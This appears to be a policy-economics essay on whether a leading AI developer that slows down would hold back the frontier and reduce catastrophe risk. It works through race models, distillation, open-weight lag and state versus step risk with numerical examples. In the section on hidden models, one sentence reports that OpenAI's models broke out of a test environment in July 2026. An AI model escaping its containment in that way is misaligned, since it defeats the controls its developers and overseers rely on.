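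The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

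OpenAI's November statement responds more directly to the charge of protecting incumbents. In it, OpenAI favours "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" and calls for shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. OpenAI also published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes this will help the industry agree on a common scale. If rivals did the same, a leader could tell sooner whether anyone was catching up and, in the race models, could relax with a smaller lead.

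Investors' reactions don't settle whether the market expects a slowdown to help the leaders. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning his second essay came out, but some funds had to buy them that day because of a change in a stock index.

Amodei's account of his strategy is in tension with the idea that a leader can slow the field by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, because they imitate it to attract staff and customers. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set a good example from second place, so it needn't race for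 first. As long as Anthropic believes its influence depends on its position, it has a reason other than profit to keep advancing its capabilities.

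## Would a leader that could itself be ruined by a disaster slow down?

The economic models above leave out catastrophes, so the leaders in them slow down only when moving faster would earn them too little. A real AI leader might also slow down because a catastrophe would end its own profits. This would be restraint rather than complacency, even if the leader cared only about itself.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this motive is strong enough to hold back two competing firms without any law. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, there is a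 risk of disaster, which can grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In the model, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Research costs nothing, so a firm that slows down gives up growth without saving money.

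One of their examples sets α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate at 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, but ten years gives fairly natural numbers. With that unit, racing raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10 percent a year, and the firm discounts future profits at 30 percent a year.

### The pacing strategy

Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always races. Its racing adds no risk, because the hazard depends only on the frontier, and the leader alone controls the frontier until the follower catches up.

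If the frontier is exactly at the safety threshold, the leader slows to speed g and keeps to it. If the frontier is moderately above the threshold, the leader pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they both wait for the threshold if necessary, then advance at speed g.

If the hazard grows gradually from zero at the threshold, the leader may race for a while before it pauses, because going slightly past the threshold adds some profit and very little risk. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, going slightly past it is as dangerous as going far past it, so the leader either pauses immediately or never does.

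### How much danger does it take?

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise as they race.

If both firms slow from full speed to speed g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the leader slows while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not it slows. These two amounts are the cutoffs that determine what the firms do.

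| Effective hazard | In the example, per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Both firms race. If they were pacing together at the threshold, either could gain by breaking away. |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Pacing is an equilibrium. Racing by both is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. |

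Even the lower cutoff, 5 percent a year, is high. Both firms would still race at a constant hazard just below it, which adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

Faster safety progress makes the firms more willing to slow down, because they lose less growth by matching it. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 1/2 to 3/4 halves both cutoffs. If the hazard rises with distance, more patient firms are also more willing to slow down, because they care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

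### A rival that never slows

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, or 9 percent a year, so both outcomes are possible. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, which is one year of progress at full speed. The table shows what the future is worth to the leader, as a multiple of its present profit per unit of time.

| Leader's plan | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader |
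|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slow to speed g until caught, then race | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slow to speed g until caught, then keep pacing | Paces too | 0.3699 |

If the leader slows to half speed, the rival takes 0.2 units of time, or two years, to catch up. The leader's profit stays flat during that time because its own slow progress exactly offsets the damage from the rival's fast progress. After discounting, those two years are worth 0.1504, and the value of everything afterward is multiplied by 0.5488. Racing from then on is worth 0.3448 before that discount, for a total of 0.3396, while pacing together is worth 0.4, for a total of 0.3699.

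The leader therefore races if it expects its rival never to slow down, although the difference is only about 1.5 percent. It slows down if it expects the rival to slow down too. Its choice depends on what the rival plans to do after catching up, which the leader has to guess about two years in advance.

The size of the lead also matters, which is a problem for the argument about secure leaders. By the model's formulas, a leader in this position would slow down if it were less than about 2.9 years ahead, but would race forever if it were further ahead. Slowing down alone is worth less to it than racing, so it slows down only because of the later period when both firms pace, and a wider lead delays that period. Above the upper cutoff, however, a leader at the threshold slows down no matter how far ahead it is.

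In the older race models, a leader with a wide lead can slow down because the follower gives up. In this model, research is free, so the follower never gives up and no lead is secure in the sense the argument requires. The model therefore applies better to a leader with persistent rivals, as in AI in late 2026, than to one whose rivals have dropped out.

### Too far ahead of safety

A leader whose capabilities are far above the safety threshold races forever, even though the danger is greatest then. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing models remain unsafe until the threshold rises to their level. The leader would have to give up growth for a long time and would probably be ruined before the wait ended.

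In the example, two evenly matched firms become unwilling to wait when the frontier is about six and a half years of progress above the threshold. If they slowed to half speed, the threshold would take 13 years to catch up. The hazard would start at about 41 percent a year and fall gradually to zero, leaving roughly a 7 percent chance of surviving the wait. Racing is even more likely to end in disaster, but profit-maximising firms prefer it because it brings in larger profits before any disaster, though almost everyone else would want them to stop.

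Self-interest can therefore hold a leader back only if the leader starts to slow early enough. A leader that has raced to gain a secure lead may by then be too far past the threshold for waiting to be worthwhile.

### Models that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by adding a delay of length L between building an AI model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly starts racing then gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. If the rival responds by racing too, the cheating firm keeps that lead and the extra profit from it until a disaster occurs.

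Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails no matter how short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay, because a firm would want to pace even if it expected its rival to race. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the delay is short enough. The table gives the longest delay that pacing can survive when the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers match the example.

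| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

These delays are long partly because the example assumes that profits grow by only 10 percent a year when both firms race. If every rate in the model were five times as high, the cutoffs would be 25 and 50 percent a year, and the 10-month delay would shrink to two months. By comparison, OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than even these higher rates imply. The more of such growth a developer expects from better models, the more danger it will accept, and the less secrecy it takes for pacing to break down.

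The model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its release. This is clearly too optimistic, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. If unreleased systems are already dangerous, secret racing is somewhat less attractive, because the developer faces the risk before it earns the profits.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The need for this may grow during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries in which computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In his illustrative example, a follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than 6 months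 if it started two years later. Monitoring that was quick enough at first might then be too slow.

Quicker detection can also make it harder for firms to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't restart once they have stopped. A firm has more reason to stop first if its rival will quickly notice. But it can also keep racing until it sees the rival stop, and it loses less by waiting when detection is faster. When each firm doubts that the other would ever stop, the temptation to wait can prevent them from stopping together.

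### What happens when profits level off?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that each advance in capability raises profit by the same percentage, however advanced the firm already is. A firm earning 100 billion dollars a year therefore makes the same choice as one earning 1 billion, because its gain from racing and its loss from disaster are both a hundred times as large. The model leaves out the diminishing gains that the argument about complacency depends on. Fudenberg and Koh extend one of their results to other profit functions, but only ones where each advance raises profit by at least a fixed percentage.

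This assumption affects whether a leader without rivals would be more careful. With constant proportional gains and a constant hazard above the threshold, a lone firm slows down only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 10 percent a year in the example. Two firms that trust each other to slow down can do so at a hazard of 5 percent. They lose less by slowing together because part of what each gains from progress comes at the other's expense. In this case, removing the rival would make the remaining firm less willing to slow.

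The comparison gives a different result when gains diminish. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm continues until the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress falls to the level of the hazard. In one example, two firms divide a prize according to their relative capability, and both the prize and the hazard grow as a firm advances. With one set of the paper's numbers, a firm whose rival never got started stops at a capability of about 1.9, because it already has 87 percent of the prize and little left to win. Two equally capable firms have half each, and both may continue to about 3.5.

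More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, competing firms that can see each other stop always go at least as far as a lone firm would before stopping. Complacency and fear of ruin reinforce each other in this model, so it is the better support for the argument about a secure leader. How well it fits AI depends on whether the gains from better models have begun to level off. Demand in late 2026 suggests they had not.

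A large enough prize can also outweigh the fear of ruin. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. But according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that can convincingly commit to slowing down should lead its competitors to do the same. In the example with the one-year lead, such a commitment would help only if it changed what the rival did after catching up.

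*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that states might, under some conditions, adopt a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

### Safety that depends on the firms

Fudenberg and Koh's model also makes the important simplification that the safety threshold moves at a fixed speed, so a leader that pauses gains only time. A real leader could move researchers and chips to safety work, which would shorten the wait and make a pause more attractive. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows faster when developers devote a larger share of their computing power to it, but with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share makes learning 1.5 times as fast. But some safety research may require more capable models, and a pause would delay that work.

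The model has only two firms. With more firms, a leader would have to guess the plans of several rivals, any of which might keep racing after catching up.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society. They also assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits. Some real developers might expect to survive an accident they caused, as Boeing has survived the 737 MAX crashes, and would then have less reason to slow down than the firms in the model.

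## If the leader slows, how much does the frontier slow?

A leader that slows down, whether from complacency or restraint, can hold the frontier back only until a rival catches up. The effect therefore depends on the size of the lead and on what the rival does in the meantime.

### The lead sets the limit

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of the normal pace, while its nearest rival keeps to that pace. The rival gains 1 − s months of progress on the leader every month, so it catches up after L/(1 − s) months. By then the leader has made sL/(1 − s) months of progress instead of the L/(1 − s) it would have made at the normal pace, a shortfall of L months. From then on the rival moves the frontier forward at the normal pace, so the frontier stays L months behind where it would have been.

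A leader four months ahead eventually delays the frontier by four months, whether it slows slightly or stops altogether. The rival catches up in four months if the leader stops, eight if it drops to half speed, and 40 if it continues at 90 percent of its normal pace.

The leader can also return to full speed before the rival catches up. Each month of delay uses up a month of lead, so a leader that is four months ahead and pauses for six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks and is still two and a half months ahead.

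A leader that halves its capability push probably won't halve its speed. In two models by the economist Li Gan, a developer must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace. Halving that computing power would leave the leader at 71 percent of its normal speed, and a rival four months behind would take about 14 months to catch up.

### When followers learn from the leader

The limit is higher if followers depend on the leader's discoveries. Suppose a fraction f of the leader's slowdown passes to the followers until they catch up. The gap closes by (1 − s)(1 − f) months of progress every month, so catching up takes L/((1 − s)(1 − f)) months and the delay at the frontier becomes L/(1 − f). With a four-month lead, half speed and f = 1/2, the followers move at three-quarters of the normal pace. They catch up after 16 months, and the frontier ends up eight months late.

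| Leader's lead | Delay if f = 0 | f = 1/4 | f = 1/2 | f = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.3 | 14 | 28 |

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models this dependence in more detail. His follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The forecasting group AI Futures Project suggested that a follower four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With a six-month lead, that matches f = 1/2 in the formula above. In Gan's model, a 12-month catch-up requires the follower to get 81 percent of its progress from the leader at first, though nobody has measured this share.

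A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries still catches up fairly soon after the leader stops, because it can keep learning from discoveries it hasn't yet absorbed. It doesn't slow at first, but does as it gets closer and has less left to learn.

A leader that slows without stopping may slow the frontier much more than the simple limit suggests. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In the simplest version, with a six-month lead, that minimum speed is about a fifth of the normal pace. If the leader moved at half speed, its lead would shrink to a little over two months and then hold steady, so the whole frontier would move at half speed for as long as the leader chose.

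This is the best case for the argument's third link, but it requires a follower with weak research of its own. Gan's follower does research at only 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace when both have the same capability. Even after it overtakes the leader, it progresses slowly because it no longer has anyone to learn from. Gan's "takeoff period" runs from AI that can automate the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one of his examples, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes this period first, after 39.6 months, compared with 18 if it had never paused.

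A follower six months behind would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. That is less than the original lead because growth in computing power lets the follower make the same progress faster than the leader did. The frontier's delay therefore depends heavily on what the nearest rival could do alone.

### What do followers take from leaders?

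The best-documented kind of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security. Both companies have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for its Kimi K3 model.

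It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek took too little from Claude to make a noticeable difference. Moonshot and MiniMax took far more, especially for coding and using software tools. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower's computing power several times as effective. But Epoch AI doubts that copying of any kind can make up for a tenfold gap in computing, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined.

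Distillation also leaves much of the work to the follower. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an author at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, with the big gains coming from reinforcement learning afterwards. A model that copies another's answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, which matters most in long tasks. The author also suspects that Chinese developers distil mainly because it costs less than hiring human experts, which they could do instead. If so, followers could still get better data after the leader stopped improving its models, but they would pay more for it.

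A leader can try to prevent the copying. In the economic model in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a large enough penalty deters it completely if the leader can reliably detect it. Keeping its best models private would also work. Either step might widen the lead (L in the formula), but it would also make followers less dependent on the leader (lowering f), so a later slowdown would affect them less.

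AI developers' methods spread even when their models aren't shared. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other developers put more effort into something once they know it can be done. Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. But large developers learn from small ones too, by hiring their researchers and reading their published work. A slower leader would give the field fewer demonstrations of what is possible, but other developers could supply some of the missing ones.

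*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier come mainly from more computing power in training, with modest contributions from methods the field shares and methods particular to one developer. This suggests that a leading rival with enough chips could keep advancing without much help from the leader. However, the analysis leaves out reasoning models, so it misses the clearest recent case of a method that spread quickly and mattered a great deal.

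Followers may also depend on leaders to attract the money they need for chips. ChatGPT's success helped push Google to hurry, and a leader's sales can lead investors to fund its rivals' data centres. If the leader slowed because customers had stopped wanting better models, investors would probably give its rivals less money too. But if it slowed for safety while demand remained strong, investors, customers and researchers might move to the rivals, which would make f negative. If rivals sped up by a quarter of the speed the leader gave up, a four-month lead would delay the frontier by only 3.2 months. Nobody seems to have measured how investment would respond, and long contracts for computing power would make any response slow.

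The followers that copy most tend to have the least computing power and are usually further behind. The delay ends when the first rival catches up. In late 2026 that rival would probably be another large developer, such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, with its own chips and methods. For such a rival, f is probably well below 1/2.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer the best measurements of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the average lag grows to six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months from January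 2023 to October 2025.

Another index shows a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. The lag looks longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble furniture.

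The four-month figure may well be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The comparison also leaves out closed developers' unreleased models.

None of these figures measures the top developer's lead over its nearest rival, which is usually another closed developer and often closer. They are more relevant to a slowdown by all the closed developers together. Open-weight developers moving at the normal pace would then limit the delay to about four to seven months, or eight to 14 if f were 1/2. They probably couldn't keep up that pace once they were in front, because they have less computing power and would no longer have more advanced models to learn from. A joint slowdown could therefore delay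 the frontier for longer than the formula implies.

### What happens when one of three level labs holds back?

The rivals' pace depends not only on what they can learn but also on how fast they choose to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that choice for three labs that start level. Each lab picks a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole takeoff period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

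The labs compete for a commercial prize worth three times what a lab has if it survives without winning. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning, but a lab that finishes a year before two rivals that are tied with each other wins only 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

Gan takes his main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, each lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose that 50 percent. The calibration is illustrative, so the results describe a scenario and don't estimate real risks. The labs also start in equal positions, so the results apply to a leader only by analogy.

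In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month sufficiently lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff period. A racing lab requires each extra month to lower it by 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

A common rule that maximised the three labs' joint value would require only 0.0025, because speeding up together does not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize. The rule would cut research to 0.06 percent of computing power, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If it could delay completion by no more than a year, research would fall to 7.7 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent.

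The table shows what happens when only one lab slows down. The completion times for the fastest labs follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Restrained lab's research share | Share its rivals then choose | Fastest labs finish after | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three held back equally | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% | – |
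| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one lab cuts its research from 50 to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The frontier reaches the end of the takeoff period only about two months late, although the restrained lab would need 69 months to get there.

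Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained lab becoming much safer, not from a slower frontier, because the model treats each lab as a separate source of danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still have dropped to about 61 percent. Their slowing down accounts for only the last four points or so. If danger depended mainly on the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint by one of three evenly matched labs would reduce risk less.

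### Why rivals might slow down or speed up

When one lab falls back, each remaining lab has a better chance of winning. It therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it more reason to be careful. But with two serious contenders instead of three, a head start also shifts the odds by more, which gives each lab more reason to rush.

Suppose each surviving lab gets 100 whether or not it wins, and the winner gets an extra 300. With three evenly matched labs, each expects 200 in total. Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of its expected total. If one lab effectively drops out, each of the others expects 250. Finishing a month earlier now raises a lab's chance by about 1.9 points, which is worth 5.6, but only 2.25 percent of the larger total. The reward for speed is now smaller relative to what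 the lab would lose in a catastrophe, so the lab slows down.

With a prize of only 50, the same calculation gives a reward of 0.71 percent before the third lab drops out and 0.75 percent afterwards. The remaining labs then speed up.

Gan finds that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the ratio of the prize to what each survivor has anyway is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is below. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio in his calibration, so slight restraint by one lab has no effect on the others. When one lab holds back almost completely, the model's formulas imply that the other two slow down whenever the prize is larger than what each would have anyway, which is why they cut their research to 35 percent in the table.

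The dividing line for slight restraint rises quickly with the number of labs, reaching 8 with four labs and 15 with five. In a crowded field, rivals are therefore more likely to respond to a small slowdown by speeding up, unless the winner takes nearly everything. Coming second in AI is already lucrative, so the prize for winning may not be much larger than what the others keep.

Unlike Gan's labs, a real leader might already have half-finished models that its rivals lacked, and current profits to protect. Gan's labs have no current profits in the calculation, so Arrow's replacement effect plays no part in their decisions. They also can't change their research share when they see a rival slow down or catch up, whereas a real leader could hold back for a few months and then resume.

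### More labs, or shared discoveries

The number of labs changes how hard each one races even if none holds back. Gan keeps each lab's computing power the same and assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given research share.

| Racing labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
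| Four or five | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under the same formula, a lone lab would choose the pace set by the common rule, because it would face no competition and would take all of the danger into account. This supports the idea that a leader without rivals would slow down, though here out of fear of ruin rather than complacency. If each extra lab instead adds its own danger, labs may give a smaller share to research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

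Complete sharing would have a similar effect to having one lab. If every lab published its capability discoveries at once, all three would advance together, and none could gain by going faster. Gan finds that they would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. This corresponds to f close to 1, where one lab's slowdown slows every lab. Real open-weight releases fall well short of complete sharing because they come late and their developers keep some research private.

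Safety commitments reduce risk much less if they don't limit the pace of research. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that sets no such limit. If the accord led each lab in the model to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule limited that research as well.

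## Does a slower frontier lower the total risk?

A leader that slows the frontier delays the next dangerous system, but also leaves everyone exposed for longer to the dangerous systems that already exist. Whether the total risk falls depends on which of these dangers is larger and on how much people learn about safety in the added months.

### State risk and step risk

A state risk comes from being in a situation, so it adds up as long as the situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth within the next ten years than within the next five. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and taking longer to move doesn't by itself make the risk larger or smaller. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

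Frontier AI seems to carry both risks that accumulate over time and risks that come with reaching a new capability. If criminals can use a model to break into hospital computers, there is some chance every month that they will do serious damage. If a developer trains the first model able to deceive its testers, it may lose control of that model whether the training took two months or four.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model that contains only state risk. Society passes through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard, and faster progress means less time at each. Speeding up therefore lowers the total risk if later levels eventually become safe. If they never do, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any pace. Stopping for good doesn't prevent a catastrophe either, because the hazard at the current level remains.

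This is a serious challenge to the argument's fourth link, but it applies to an acceleration of all technology at once. When an AI leader slows down, software repairs, vaccine research and lawmaking can continue at their old speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show why this matters with a second example, in which danger grows with technology but precautions improve with time alone. The hazard at time t is the technology level, (1 + t)^k, divided by (1 + t)². If k is below 1, the total hazard over the whole future is 1/(1 − k). Faster technology always raises the risk in this example. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 26 percent with k = 1/4, 14 percent with k = 1/2, and zero with k at 1 or above.

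A slower frontier also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. Natural dangers add very little risk over a few years, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that their chance of causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. War and engineered diseases are probably much more dangerous, but AI could increase those risks as well as reduce them.

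### One year or two

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose capability rises from today's level to some later, well-understood stage over T months. The state hazard is 0.01 a month. The steps along the way add a total hazard of 0.5, spread evenly over the period, which comes to 0.5/T a month. Safety learning lowers both kinds of hazard at a rate v, so after t months each has shrunk by a factor of exp(−vt). Adding up the hazard from start to finish gives

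H = (0.01 + 0.5/T) × (1 − exp(−vT)) / v

and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Without any learning, H is simply 0.01T + 0.5.

| Months to the later stage | Learning rate per month | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 0.12 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 24 | None | 0.24 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 30% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 24% |
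| 24 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 35% |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 18% |

Without learning, the second year adds state risk without reducing step risk, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 46 to 52 percent. With a learning rate of 0.1, developers know more when they take the later steps, and the chance falls from 30 to 24 percent.

In the fifth row, the leader halves its safety learning along with its pace. It therefore knows as much about safety at each capability level as it would have at the faster pace. The step hazard stays at 0.29, the state hazard doubles, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 30 to 35 percent. The second year lowers the risk only if learning continues at about 69 percent or more of its original speed.

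This is why complacency and restraint can have opposite effects on risk even if they slow the frontier equally. A complacent leader has no particular reason to protect its safety budget and may well cut it when there are fewer new models to test. A leader exercising restraint would presumably spend more on safety, as in the last row.

The same comparison can be made for a smaller slowdown, using the earlier example of a developer that takes 15 of its 100 chips away from capability research. Under the square-root relation in Gan's models, cutting that research from 45 chips to 30 would lengthen a 12-month path to 14.7 months, provided no rival took over the frontier. If the 15 chips go to customers and safety learning stays the same, the chance of catastrophe falls from 30 to 29 percent. If they go to safety research, it has four times as many chips as before. Learning is then 1.5 times as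 fast under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 23 percent. The same increase in safety research without any delay would lower it to 25 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the safety work.

### When hurrying is itself dangerous

In the illustration, a step is equally dangerous however quickly a developer takes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption with an exponent, ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the step hazard per month by 2^ζ but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). It stays the same if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by 29 percent if ζ is 1/2.

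A value below 1 is possible when one precaution covers many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works about as well whether one laboratory or ten could cause an outbreak. For frontier AI, a value above 1 seems more likely, because a developer in a hurry may shorten its tests or start training the next model before it understands the faults of the last one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety practices.

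If hurrying is dangerous, slowing down can reduce risk even when nobody learns anything from the extra time. With ζ = 2 and no learning, taking 24 months instead of 12 halves the step hazard to 0.25 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 46 to 39 percent. Going much slower would raise the chance of catastrophe again, because the state risk keeps adding up. With these numbers, the total risk is lowest at a little over two years.

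In a later version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the general point that when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest growth rate may be limited but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add that this rate "may easily be high".

Part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so growth leads governments to take the danger seriously sooner. In one of their examples, leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of surviving indefinitely by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent. A delay of several months at the AI frontier would presumably have a far smaller effect of this kind, since it would hardly change how rich anyone was. The effect also depends on governments choosing well between consumption and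 safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and the White House accord falls well short of the policy they assume.

### Who does the learning?

Only the leading company can learn some safety lessons, because nobody else has full access to its strongest models. But outside researchers can study models that are open or already on sale, software companies can repair flaws, and legislators can write rules. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Much of this work takes months or years no matter how fast the leader moves.

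Suppose that in the illustration, the leader and outsiders each do half of the learning. If a complacent leader doubles the time to 24 months and halves its own safety work, the overall learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.075. The chance of catastrophe is then 29 percent, almost the same as the 30 percent at the original pace. Complacency therefore does more good, or less harm, when the leader does little of the learning.

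The leader's share of safety work may matter more than the size of its safety team suggests because, as Amodei points out, rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. If the leader neglected this work, rivals would have less to copy, and the lack would matter most when they reached the same capability level.

### Does it take a frontier model to learn?

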